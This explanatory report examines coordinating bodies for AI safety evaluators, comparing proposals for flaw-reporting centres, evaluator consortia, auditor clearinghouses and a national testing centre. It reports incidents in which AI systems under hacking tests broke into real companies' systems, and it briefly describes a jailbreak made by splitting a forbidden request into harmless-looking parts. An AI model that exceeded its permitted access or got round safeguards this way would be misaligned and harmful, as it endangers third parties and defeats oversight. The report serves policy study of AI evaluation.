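# Coordinating bodies for AI safety evaluators and their effects on information sharing

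## Who evaluates AI systems, and what stops them from sharing

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system has dangerous capabilities, behaves in ways its makers did not intend, or has safeguards that a determined user can defeat. A tester might check whether a model can guide a novice through making a toxic chemical, break into a company's network, or mislead the people who supervise it. An evaluator is anyone who does this work or examines a developer's safety practices. AI companies evaluate their own models, private organisations evaluate them from outside, and public bodies in several countries test them for risks to national security. Each has some of the available knowledge about the most capable systems, and much of it does not reach the others. One proposed remedy is a body that would oversee evaluators or coordinate between them. It could improve decisions or mainly add bureaucracy,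 depending first on what the evaluators know separately and why they don't share it.

### What each group knows

The companies that develop AI models know the most about them and know it earliest. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta can test a model before anyone outside has heard of it and read the logs of what it did in training. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described technical expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of companies, with the US government trying to catch up (CNAS, 2025). *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the means to restrain AI, warns that if governments have no visibility into development, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew about it.

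Independent evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests the security of AI systems, are separate from both developers and government. The developer decides what they can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that they often get only "black-box" access, meaning they can send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning, but cannot inspect its internal workings. Time is also short. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper links such limits to false negatives, in which an evaluator misses a dangerous capability. Independent evaluators have test methods that a developer lacks, and they can see across companies because one evaluator may test the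 models of several rivals.

Government testers are public bodies that evaluate models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre. Both are small by industry standards. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Government testers contribute knowledge of threats, some of it classified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which says that assessing some catastrophic risks will "necessarily include working with government officials". Governments also have tests that few others can see. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI developed with CAISSI.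 Scale withholds the questions from the models so that a high score cannot come from memory.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates what happens when related information stays with separate organizations. During a test of hacking ability, a system running on OpenAI's models broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed and contained the attack, but OpenAI didn't trace it to its own test until five days later, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*. Until then, nobody had connected Hugging Face's traces of the break-in with OpenAI's records of the test.

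### The barriers to sharing

Independent evaluators sign confidentiality agreements with the companies they test, and Charnock and colleagues list such agreements among the safeguards that could make companies readier to grant deeper access. The contract that gives an evaluator access may therefore also limit what it can say afterwards, and to whom. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) traces how models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into real companies' systems during tests run by the evaluator Irregular in May 2026. OpenAI blamed a misconfigured environment in which the models had live internet access although their instructions described a simulation. Irregular told the developers in late July, and the four companies disclosed the breaches separately over seven weeks. Irregular did not publicly confirm until September that all the breaches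 belonged to one issue. It may have held back because of its contracts or out of ordinary commercial caution, but it is unclear which. The delay mattered for the diagnosis because, as Constantin observes, a single faulty test environment points to a problem with managing a supplier rather than with what four laboratories' models can do.

One worry is that evaluators will learn trade secrets in passing. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier research showing that even an outsider with partial access can work out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. They also point out that an evaluator who reviews several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. They think companies can manage both risks with tools that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, though these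 take staff time that developers may not have. A body that collected findings from every developer would face the same problem on a larger scale, because a single leak could expose all of them.

Much of the difficulty with competition law is uncertainty about what it forbids. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, about "adversarial distillation", in which an outsider trains a copycat model on their models' outputs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* calls the collaboration rare. Yet the three companies are unsure how much they may legally tell one another, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat*. Just Security, a journal of security law and policy, treats the episode as a case of antitrust fear deterring useful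 cooperation, and adds that formal opinions from the US competition agencies often take months.

Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects statements by current and former officials at the antitrust agencies who doubt that AI companies need an exemption to cooperate on safety. It also notes that in 2014 the agencies said properly designed exchanges of technical cyber-threat information were unlikely to raise concerns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a "narrow waiver" for safety conversations, but OpenAI's top lobbyist saw no need for one, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) favours an exemption modelled on the one in the 2015 US cybersecurity sharing law. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's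 *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies.

Mondaq distinguishes reports of attacks, weaknesses and incidents, which are fairly safe to share, from exchanges about what a model can do or when it will be released, which are closer to the kind of coordination the law prohibits. This matters for evaluators because the result rivals might most need, that an unreleased model has a new dangerous capability, is among the riskier ones for a developer to share directly with a competitor. Sharing it with a government tester should raise fewer legal problems, because the tester doesn't compete with developers.

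Classification keeps government knowledge from companies and independent evaluators. US Executive Order 14409 provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, with "trusted partners" whom the government selects. An essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects that this arrangement lets the same group set standards and check whether they are met, with no outside party equipped to catch errors. It adds that the order has no established criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The government can also withhold findings without classifying them. The Associated Press reports that CAISSI stopped publishing its reports on AI systems in 2026 and that Congress began asking why in August.

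National borders limit who counts as a trusted recipient of safety findings. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the ten members of an international network of government testers, which include the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union but not China. Chinese companies release many models that anyone can download and run, and people in member countries use them. If British testers find a way to defeat such a model's safeguards, they can tell Canadian or Singaporean testers through the network, but not Chinese ones. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also lists export controls among the legal risks for companies that make agreements with each other across borders.

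Some findings are dangerous to publish, because a full account of how a tester got a model to ignore its safeguards also shows others how to do it. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, faced a similar problem when a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Publishing that test in full would reveal the flaws. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), he says that a single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends sharing different information with different audiences. The public would get enough to understand a result, vetted bodies such as governments would get more sensitive material under controls, and the developer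 would get the detailed vulnerabilities it has to fix. The Canadian department also gives a second reason to withhold information, which is that a published test can end up in developers' training data and then no longer measure anything. Evaluators who want sound results in the future therefore have to withhold part of their method from developers, even though developers would like to check it.

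A company may also prefer to keep bad news private. When Irregular told Google that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems, Google decided that it did not need to tell the public, because the model had done no damage. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google confirmed the breaches after The Wall Street Journal had revealed them. Google did make sure that the three companies knew, and it notified the authorities, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to tell the public about similar incidents. Evaluators also have an incentive to keep bad news private. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who wrote two new laws on AI auditors, says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all.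 No pressure* (2026) that contracts between evaluators and the companies they examine can create a conflict of interest.

### What a coordinating body could do

A coordinating body is an organisation whose task is to connect, assign, standardise or direct the work of several evaluators. This definition covers both an annual conference and a national regulator, so it helps to separate the powers such a body might hold. They are listed here from weakest to strongest, with the weakest leaving everyone else the most freedom.

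| Power | What the body does | What the others still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Convening | Brings evaluators together to compare methods and problems | Everything, including whether to attend |
| Routing findings | Receives findings or requests and passes them to those who need them | What to send |
| Setting standards | Lays down how to test, what to report and who qualifies as an evaluator | Whom to hire and which models to test |
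| Assigning evaluators | Chooses which evaluator examines which developer | How to carry out the test |
| Directing evaluators | Orders particular tests, sets deadlines and demands the results | Day-to-day technical judgement |

The international network of government testers mostly convenes its members, who met in Seoul in 2026 and completed a first document of best practice. The Frontier Model Forum routes findings when it passes on information about distillation. A body that routes findings without commanding the senders is a clearing house. It may also pool the findings, which means combining them so that one analyst can judge them together. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a body to set standards by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The Federation of American Scientists' *We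 Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an organisation that would accredit and fund evaluators. This would be a step towards assigning them, since the tested company would no longer be their only source of income. The best-documented precedent for a body that directs others comes from outside AI. In 2004, US law set the Director of National Intelligence over the country's intelligence agencies.

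A coordinating body needs different powers to address different barriers to sharing. Routing is enough when two organisations are willing to talk but do not know that they should, as with Hugging Face and OpenAI in July. It does little when a company prefers not to share, because the sender still chooses what to send. Assigning evaluators weakens the conflict of interest that Bauer-Kahan describes. No power on the scale makes a hazardous finding safe to publish, and a body that collects many such findings becomes a more attractive target for thieves.

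### How to tell whether sharing helps

Readers can judge the evidence about any coordinating body by asking whether anyone sent the finding, how fast it arrived, whether the recipient understood it, whether it changed a decision, and whether that decision avoided harm.

Most existing scorecards assess only the early steps of information sharing. In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores them on whether they share with other companies, share with government, and have joined a forum for sharing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company 25 per cent for sharing because its framework did not specify what it would share or when.

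Irregular's warning reached the developers about two months after the tests. When an evaluator has less than a week before a model's release, a warning that takes two months arrives too late to affect the decision to release.

A recipient's understanding of a result is harder to observe and easy to overestimate. The Canadian department gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 test questions correctly. Its true rate on similar questions could plausibly be from 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better, and a recipient who sees only the two scores may rank the models wrongly. Even a precise score doesn't show how much danger the model poses, and *The Closing Window* describes translating benchmark scores into risk as an unsolved problem.

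Showing that information changed a decision requires knowing what the recipient would have done without it. Holland & Knight recount that after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training, a late stage in building a model, and slowed other development. The incident is a plausible cause of that change. Showing that harm was avoided is even harder, because the harmful events did not happen.

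It is tempting to count messages and infer safety from the total, because messages are the easiest of these things to count. The inference fails for a reason that simple arithmetic brings out. Of *N* findings, the number that end up preventing harm is

*N* × *s* × *t* × *u* × *d* × *h*,

where *s* is the share that someone sends, *t* the share of those that arrive in time, *u* the share of those that the recipient understands, *d* the share of those that change a decision, and *h* the share of those decisions that avoid harm. A rise in *s* raises the total only if the other terms hold up, and they may not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators produce 100 findings, that every message arrives in time, and that a government office has the staff to study 20 reports properly. If evaluators send 40, the office understands half of them. If a new clearing house doubles the flow to 80,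 it understands a quarter, and the number it understands is still 20. The result could even be worse: if the office picks its 20 at random, it has one chance in four of studying a crucial report that was among the original 40, where before it had one in two.

The counts can mislead in other ways. If a body judges senders by how many reports they share, they can meet the target with findings that embarrass nobody. A year with more dangerous incidents will produce both more reports and more harm, so sharing will look busy if judged by the number of reports and useless if judged by the amount of harm. Harm can also fall without any sharing. For example, Hugging Face contained the July intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own test had caused it.

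## Proposed designs for a coordinating body

In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document in which they made a voluntary promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators still lack uniform rules and have an unequal relationship with the companies they assess. Someone has to decide which evaluator examines which company, who pays and who sees the results. Several groups have published designs for a body that would make some of these decisions.

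Some designers mainly want a finding to reach everyone it concerns. Others want to stop companies from choosing and paying their own evaluators, and a body can do this well without sharing findings beyond the company evaluated.

A hypothetical case helps compare the designs. An independent evaluator, under contract with company A, finds that people can get past the safeguards of A's newest model by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. Company B trained its safeguards in a similar way, so its model, already on the market, probably has the same fault. At present, the evaluator tells A, but its contract determines whether it may tell anyone else, so B may not learn of the fault until someone exploits it.

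### A centre that passes on reports of flaws

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose a clearing house called the AI Disclosure Coordination Center. They describe flaws as "transferable" because a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones. They observe that many researchers who find a flaw report it to nobody, or to one developer when several need to know. Their article summarises a longer paper by 34 authors, whose employers include Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face.

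The finder of a flaw would send the Center a standard form, the AI Flaw Report. It would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, list the policies it violates and include tags that help others decide how urgent it is. If the flaw lies in what a model writes, the finder would also state how often the bad output appears, because a trick that works once in a thousand attempts calls for a different response from one that works every other time. The Center would then send the report to those who can act on it, including developers, training data suppliers, sites that host models, app makers and government agencies. The Center would set a delay before the public hears about sensitive flaws, and could extend it if developers needed more time for repairs.

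In the example, B would hear from the Center before the public did. However, the report might never reach the Center, because the evaluator has a contract with A and would probably need A's permission to file it. Longpre and Appel concentrate on third-party researchers, who have no contract with the developer. They ask developers to promise these researchers a "safe harbor", meaning that the company won't take legal action against anyone who follows its rules for testing. The Center would also have to work out that B's model is at risk, which Longpre and Appel acknowledge is difficult because companies build models into products without the public knowing. Even then, B could ignore the report, since the Center would have no power to order a repair.

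The most serious objection is that reports could help attackers. If the Center sends instructions for defeating safeguards to a dozen companies, a leak from any of them endangers the users of all twelve. Longpre and Appel accept that transferable flaws are riskier to disclose before they are repaired, and they propose delaying publication for this reason. The delay would not stop recipients from leaking a report, so the Center would probably also have to limit who receives the instructions for reproducing a flaw. Longpre and Appel ask developers to pay for reporting systems and for rewards to people who find flaws, but they do not say who would fund or run the Center.

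### A consortium of developers and evaluators

Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, had already proposed a body with much wider duties. They could then list only six outside organisations that tested the most advanced models for large-scale risks. They judged that only one, the research institute RAND, had a strong record of objective research, and that the others had close ties to the developers. They also feared that, as the field grew, a law requiring a certificate from any accredited evaluator would lead companies to choose the least demanding one, since its certificate would count as much as a strict one's.

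The proposed consortium would include both developers and evaluators, though not necessarily on equal terms. Members with a conflict of interest might attend without voting on standards. A developer would apply to the consortium before training a large model. The consortium would classify the model as "frontier" or "fringe", based mainly on the amount of computing power involved. A fringe model would be similar in scale to a generation of models that evaluators already understood. The consortium would then assign frontier models to evaluators it had certified for particular risks, and each evaluator would recommend approval or rejection.

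The consortium would also set the price of each kind of evaluation, so that evaluators would not all specialise in the same profitable kind. The authors suggest that this might need an exception from US competition law. They consider hiding evaluators' identities from the developer, so that nobody would lose future work by rejecting a model, but doubt this is realistic in a field where most people know each other. They want several evaluators to examine each frontier model, because they regard diversity and redundancy as the best safeguards against a wrong result while the science is so uncertain.

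When an evaluator discovered a dangerous new capability, the consortium would quickly tell other evaluators and developers, much as security researchers warn each other about unpatched software flaws. It could share news of one developer's weak safeguard in the same way, so that others would hear early. The consortium could also coordinate a response, such as having all developers whose models may have the same problem pause training or release together.

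The message would stop if A had never applied to the consortium, or if B was not a member. The consortium could not compel either company by itself. It would need governments to require approval from its certified evaluators. The proposal lists a lack of enforcement power among the ways the consortium could fail. It also warns that developers could turn the consortium into a lobbying group, or that it could become a "zombie", an organisation that continues to exist after its best staff have left and its work has stalled.

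Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider funding the body through developer fees, government money or a mixture of the two, but do not choose between them. They are interested in CERN, the European physics laboratory, where member states contribute according to the size of their economies but have one vote each. Larger contributors have sometimes tried to gain more influence over CERN, mostly without success.

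The paper proposing the consortium acknowledges that a consortium could make coordination harder by adding another layer of communication, but argues that a central body would replace many separate relationships. Twenty organisations that all deal directly with each other have 190 relationships to maintain, while twenty that deal with one central body have twenty. However, a single message may well take longer to arrive through a consortium. If its contract allowed, A's evaluator could telephone B within the hour, whereas a consortium would have to receive the finding, check it and forward it. A consortium would help most where two organisations would otherwise never have spoken.

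### A clearinghouse that chooses the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists proposed an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse on 28 September 2026. The name is slightly misleading, because the body would match auditors with developers rather than pass findings between them. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, point out that carmakers do not grade their own crash tests and drug companies do not certify their own medicines. They argue that AI companies still either test their own models or pick the firm that does.

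One proposal is for a federal clearinghouse, with government oversight of the auditing firms. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, use fees from companies that opt in to support a market of auditors, and assign auditors to developers. Its proponents chose private auditors under federal supervision partly because they expect two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, to weaken independent federal agencies as neutral technical overseers.

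*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) sets out how to finance a similar idea. Each leading developer would pay perhaps 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie put that spending at $19 billion to $100 billion for each of the top companies, so each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million.

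Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as a warning. It earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose books it audited, and overlooked signs of the fraud that led to Enron's collapse. The fund would move assessors to another company after a set period so that they don't grow dependent on one client, and would give them a protected way to report interference. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, because rivals that pool money may attract the attention of competition authorities.

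In the example, A's evaluator would have less reason to soften its report if a neutral body had assigned the evaluator. A would learn of the fault at once. It is less certain that B would learn of it, because none of the Federation's four recommendations is a channel for passing findings to other developers. B might find out if the clearinghouse later sent it an auditor who knew to look for the same weakness, but that could be months after A had fixed its own system. A company could also decline to opt in. Pressure on it would then have to come mainly from other sources, such as the European Union, California and New York AI laws that Garcia and Siegel Singh cite.

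The hardest objection to a federal clearinghouse is that it would be exposed to political pressure. If pressure on federal agencies is growing, as the proposal's own account of Washington suggests, an administration could press the officials who assign auditors. The proposal would leave the technical work to private firms and have Congress give the government a supervising role. This would protect the content of an audit better than the choice of auditor, but the clearinghouse is valuable because it makes that choice.

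### Separate bodies for standards, tools and tests

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that oversees US brokers. FINRA and its predecessors relied on people in the industry to write rules, inspect firms and expel offenders, while a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervised them (Cato Institute, 2026). Under Hassabis's plan, developers would submit models for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities up to thirty days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective.

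An essay in Tech Policy Press objects that the plan places measurement inside the institutions it is meant to measure. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) share the concern about funding and compare the arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis because debt issuers paid for the ratings. However, they think a body like FINRA could work if its designers split it into three parts with separate finances.

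- **Specifications.** One part would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, with no money at all from AI companies.
- **Infrastructure.** The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation that builds benchmarks, so that results from different evaluators were comparable.
- **Evaluation.** Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the tests and coordinate the evaluators who already exist. The authors suggest pairing RAND, for its experience with classified research, with a civil-rights organisation such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

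Allied governments and public-interest groups would have seats on the coordinating body. A company would commit money and access to its models, including unreleased ones, in a single agreement lasting several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. A small group inside the intelligence agencies would tell the evaluators about threats but would not write the tests.

Nguyen and colleagues also specify who would see the results. The public would get unclassified ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and officials with security clearance would get the details of dangerous capabilities. In the example, A would receive a full account of its fault and the public would see a rating. B fits none of these categories, so it would have to rely on coordination among the evaluators. An organisation that tested both companies with the same tools could try the trick on B's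 model and report the result to B as a finding about B's own model, without handing over A's confidential report. This could still fail if the evaluator's agreement with A barred it from using what it had learned there to plan tests elsewhere. A rule that lets evaluators reuse a method without naming the company where they found it would solve much of this problem.

The objection about industry money still applies when companies pay only for the tools, because tools make some dangers easier to measure than others and companies could fund the convenient ones. Under the proposal, people whom the industry does not pay would already have decided what the tools must measure. This is a reasonable defence, but it assumes that the specifications are good, and by the proposal's own account there is no settled science of frontier assessment. Early results would therefore be labelled provisional, and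 certification would cover a company's continuing processes rather than a single test of a single model. The proposal's multi-year agreements also bind only companies that sign. Hassabis's plan would have the strongest hold of any of these proposals over a company that refuses, because a company would have to take part in order to release a model in the United States.

### A stronger national centre

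The Federation of American Scientists' earlier plan, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would put most of the work inside government. It proposes expanding CAISSI, then called CAISI, into "CAISI+". Congress would provide $155 million to $275 million to set it up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run it, at least six times the $10 million a year that CAISSI had. CAISI+ would have 80 to 150 technical staff and separate divisions for evaluation, emergencies and research.

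Security is much of what makes the centre hard to build. Some tests require a copy of a model's weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The centre would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train Llama 3.1, but it would have to defend them against foreign governments. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that if the centre could not do this, holding model weights would carry an unacceptable risk of theft, which would severely limit its tests.

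The centre would send its most urgent findings to the President. Its director would be the principal adviser to the President and the National Security Council on AI risks. The director could also put assessments into the President's daily intelligence briefing, call emergency meetings and issue formal threat warnings. The centre would coordinate with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. Some of these departments and agencies already test models together through a taskforce called TRAINS.

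If the centre discovered A's fault in its own tests, it could tell A, and it could tell the President the same day if the danger was severe. It could then test B's model if B had agreed. But the plan does not list a duty to warn other developers, so the President could know about the fault before B did. If A's contracted evaluator discovered the fault instead, the centre might never hear of it, because the plan only asks officials to consider a national system for reporting incidents.

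In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) argues that reviewing a model without any consequence is not meaningful oversight, and notes that the existing centre works through voluntary agreements. She was criticising a later White House idea, but her argument also applies to the Federation's plan, which would begin with those same agreements. Under the plan, the White House would then study which powers current law already provides and tell Congress what is missing. These might include the power to demand documents, as transport accident investigators can, or to require access to models. Her objection would therefore remain unanswered until Congress acts. Government auditors would also review the centre after three years, which would at least show whether voluntary access had been enough.

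### California's register of auditors

California has enacted a much weaker arrangement. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, and a companion law, SB 813. Richard Ramos reports that SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, until 1 January 2029 to open the register. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The agency will publish each auditor's certifications, services and methods, with a notice that registration is not a state endorsement. Auditors will pay annual fees, limited to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency estimated this cost at $5 million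 to $10 million a year, although that was for an earlier version of the bill.

The law covers audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may fall outside it. If the evaluator in the example was conducting a covered audit, it would have to give A a report of the results, possible remedies and any gaps in the access A had allowed. The auditor must keep the records for ten years, but the law does not require it to send the report to the state or B, or to publish it. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier version that would have forbidden auditors to disclose confidential information except in certain circumstances. The final law neither requires nor forbids the auditor to warn B, so whether it may do so probably depends on its contract with A. The law protects an auditing firm's employees only when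 they report misconduct by the firm itself, so an employee who wanted to expose a danger in A's model would have to look for protection elsewhere.

The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor notice and a chance to correct the problem, and it can refer the auditor to the Attorney General. AB 1405 gives the agency no power over a developer that refuses an audit.

A more basic complaint is that A still chooses and pays its auditor. Under the law, reasonable payment for an audit does not by itself breach the rules on independence. The law addresses the conflict of interest by limiting other ties. Auditors may not audit their own work, negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or assign anyone who worked there on the same subject in the previous twelve months. The earlier version would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for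 twelve months after the audit. Without that rule, an auditor could go easy on the company in the hope of a job there, as long as nobody discusses the job until the audit is over.

### The designs compared

Several of these designs would work better together. The Disclosure Coordination Center depends on evaluators being free to report flaws, and a body that assigns evaluators is well placed to write contracts that protect this freedom. If the Clearinghouse required every audit contract to let the auditor file a flaw report, B would hear about the fault without depending on A's goodwill. Koivula and Tlaie's fund could make the same requirement a condition of its funding.

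| Design | Main power | Who pays | How B would hear | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure Coordination Center | Routes reports | Undecided | From the Center, before the public | An evaluator under contract may need A's permission to report |
| International consortium | Certifies and assigns evaluators | Undecided: companies, governments or both | From the consortium, if B is a member | Needs governments to enforce its decisions |
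| Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse | Accredits and assigns auditors | Companies that opt in | If an auditor later tests B for the fault | Companies can decline to opt in |
| Separate standards, tools and tests | Sets standards and secures access by agreement | Neutral funders for standards, companies for tools | If an evaluator tries the same trick on B's model | Other developers have no place in the rules on who sees results |
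| National centre (CAISI+) | Tests models and warns the President | Congress | If the centre tests B or chooses to warn it | Access to models is voluntary |
| California's register | Sets rules for auditors | Auditors, through fees | If A's contract lets the auditor tell B | A still chooses and pays its auditor |

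## What theory predicts about central coordination

Long before AI safety testing began, economists and political scientists were studying when an organisation does better if its units report to a centre that decides for them, and when it does better if the units talk to each other and decide for themselves. Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008) introduces the problem through the American argument over appointing a single director of national intelligence. Supporters wanted agencies to exchange information better, while opponents thought some competition between them was healthy. A formal model can show which assumptions each side of such an argument needs, though it can't settle the argument.

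### Deciding centrally or talking directly

*When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) concerns an organisation with two divisions, each run by a manager who knows local conditions that nobody else can observe. Each division's decision should suit those conditions but also be consistent with the other division's decision. In AI evaluation, the divisions might be government testers in two countries, each choosing how strict a test should be. Each wants a standard that suits the threats it knows about, but if their standards differ, developers face conflicting demands and nobody can easily compare the results.

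Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the decisions, and *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ the local conditions. The payoff to the first division is

*π*₁ = −(*d*₁ − *θ*₁)² − *δ*(*d*₁ − *d*₂)²

and the second division's payoff has the same form. The first term is the loss from a decision that fits local conditions badly. The second is the loss from inconsistency, and *δ* measures how much consistency matters compared with local fit.

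Manager 1 maximises *λπ*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*π*₂, where *λ* lies between ½ and 1. At ½ the manager cares equally about both divisions, and at 1 only about their own. Outside the model, *λ* would depend on things like budgets and prestige. An organisation that keeps a finding to itself may gain influence, while others are worse off for not knowing it. Headquarters maximises *π*₁ + *π*₂, so it weighs both divisions equally, but it observes nothing directly.

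The two managers can send messages but can't prove they are true. Game theorists call such messages "cheap talk". Under centralisation, both managers report to headquarters, which makes both decisions. Under decentralisation, they report to each other and each makes their own decision.

Managers exaggerate in both arrangements. A manager whose local conditions call for a very strict standard expects headquarters to compromise between the two divisions, and so describes those conditions as more extreme than they are. Headquarters knows this and discounts the message. In equilibrium, each manager reveals only a range within which the local conditions lie, and the ranges get wider as the conditions become more unusual. Messages are therefore least precise when conditions are most unusual, which is worrying if the message is a warning.

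As consistency becomes more important (a higher *δ*), managers reveal less to headquarters and more to each other. Headquarters compromises more, so managers exaggerate more when they report to it. Each manager also becomes keener to match the other's decision, so they pay more attention to each other's messages and have less reason to exaggerate to each other. If *λ* is 0.6 and *δ* is 1, the paper's formulas imply that messages leave 3.6 per cent of the variance in a division's conditions unexplained for headquarters and 6.4 per cent for the other manager. When *δ* is 10, the figures are 5.0 and 5.4 per cent. Managers always tell headquarters more than they tell each other, but the difference shrinks towards zero as *δ* rises.

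Decentralisation can therefore do better even when coordination matters greatly, since managers keep their detailed knowledge of their own conditions and headquarters has lost most of its advantage in communication. Alonso and colleagues prove that decentralisation does better at every positive value of *δ* when *λ* is between ½ and 17/28 (about 0.61). At the upper limit, managers give their own division about one and a half times the weight of the other. Decentralisation also does better at any level of bias if *δ* is small enough. Centralisation does better only when both the bias and the need for consistency are strong.

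The size of the difference also matters. The table below applies the paper's formulas to three cases and shows how much each arrangement adds to the loss that even a perfectly informed headquarters could not avoid.

| Bias (*λ*) | Need for consistency (*δ*) | Extra loss, decentralised | Extra loss, centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 5% | 5% (slightly higher) |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 15% |

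When managers are only mildly biased towards their own divisions, the two arrangements perform nearly equally well, and the gap narrows further as *δ* rises. Although the model favours decentralisation in these conditions, centralising does little harm. The differences are larger when managers care only about their own division. Rival AI developers are probably closer to that extreme than government testers in allied countries, so the model supports giving a centre authority over developers more strongly than giving it authority over testers.

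Alonso and colleagues also consider what happens if one division decides first. That division adapts more closely to its own conditions because it knows the second will have to adjust, which gives the second a stronger reason to exaggerate. This favours centralisation, which now performs better at any level of bias if consistency matters enough. Decentralisation still performs better at any given *δ* if the bias is small enough. The case resembles a developer that releases a model and leaves a government tester to deal with the consequences.

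The paper offers company histories as informal evidence, since its authors knew of no statistical tests of such predictions. Before 1918, managers at General Motors received a share of their own division's profits, regardless of how the rest of the company did. The company later set up committees where divisions could exchange ideas and changed its bonuses to also reward contributions to overall profit. BP's oil exploration business made similar changes in the 1990s, after splitting itself into almost 50 units. Both companies made decentralisation work partly by reducing *λ*. Independent companies have fewer ways to do this, because none of them sets the others' pay.

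The model's headquarters takes over the decisions, so it resembles a body that directs evaluators. A clearing house leaves the decisions with others, so it is closer to the model's decentralised arrangement, but with better channels between the managers. The model's assumption that messages can't be proved is also too strong for some AI findings, because an evaluator can hand over logs, or a prompt that makes an AI system misbehave, and the recipient can check them.

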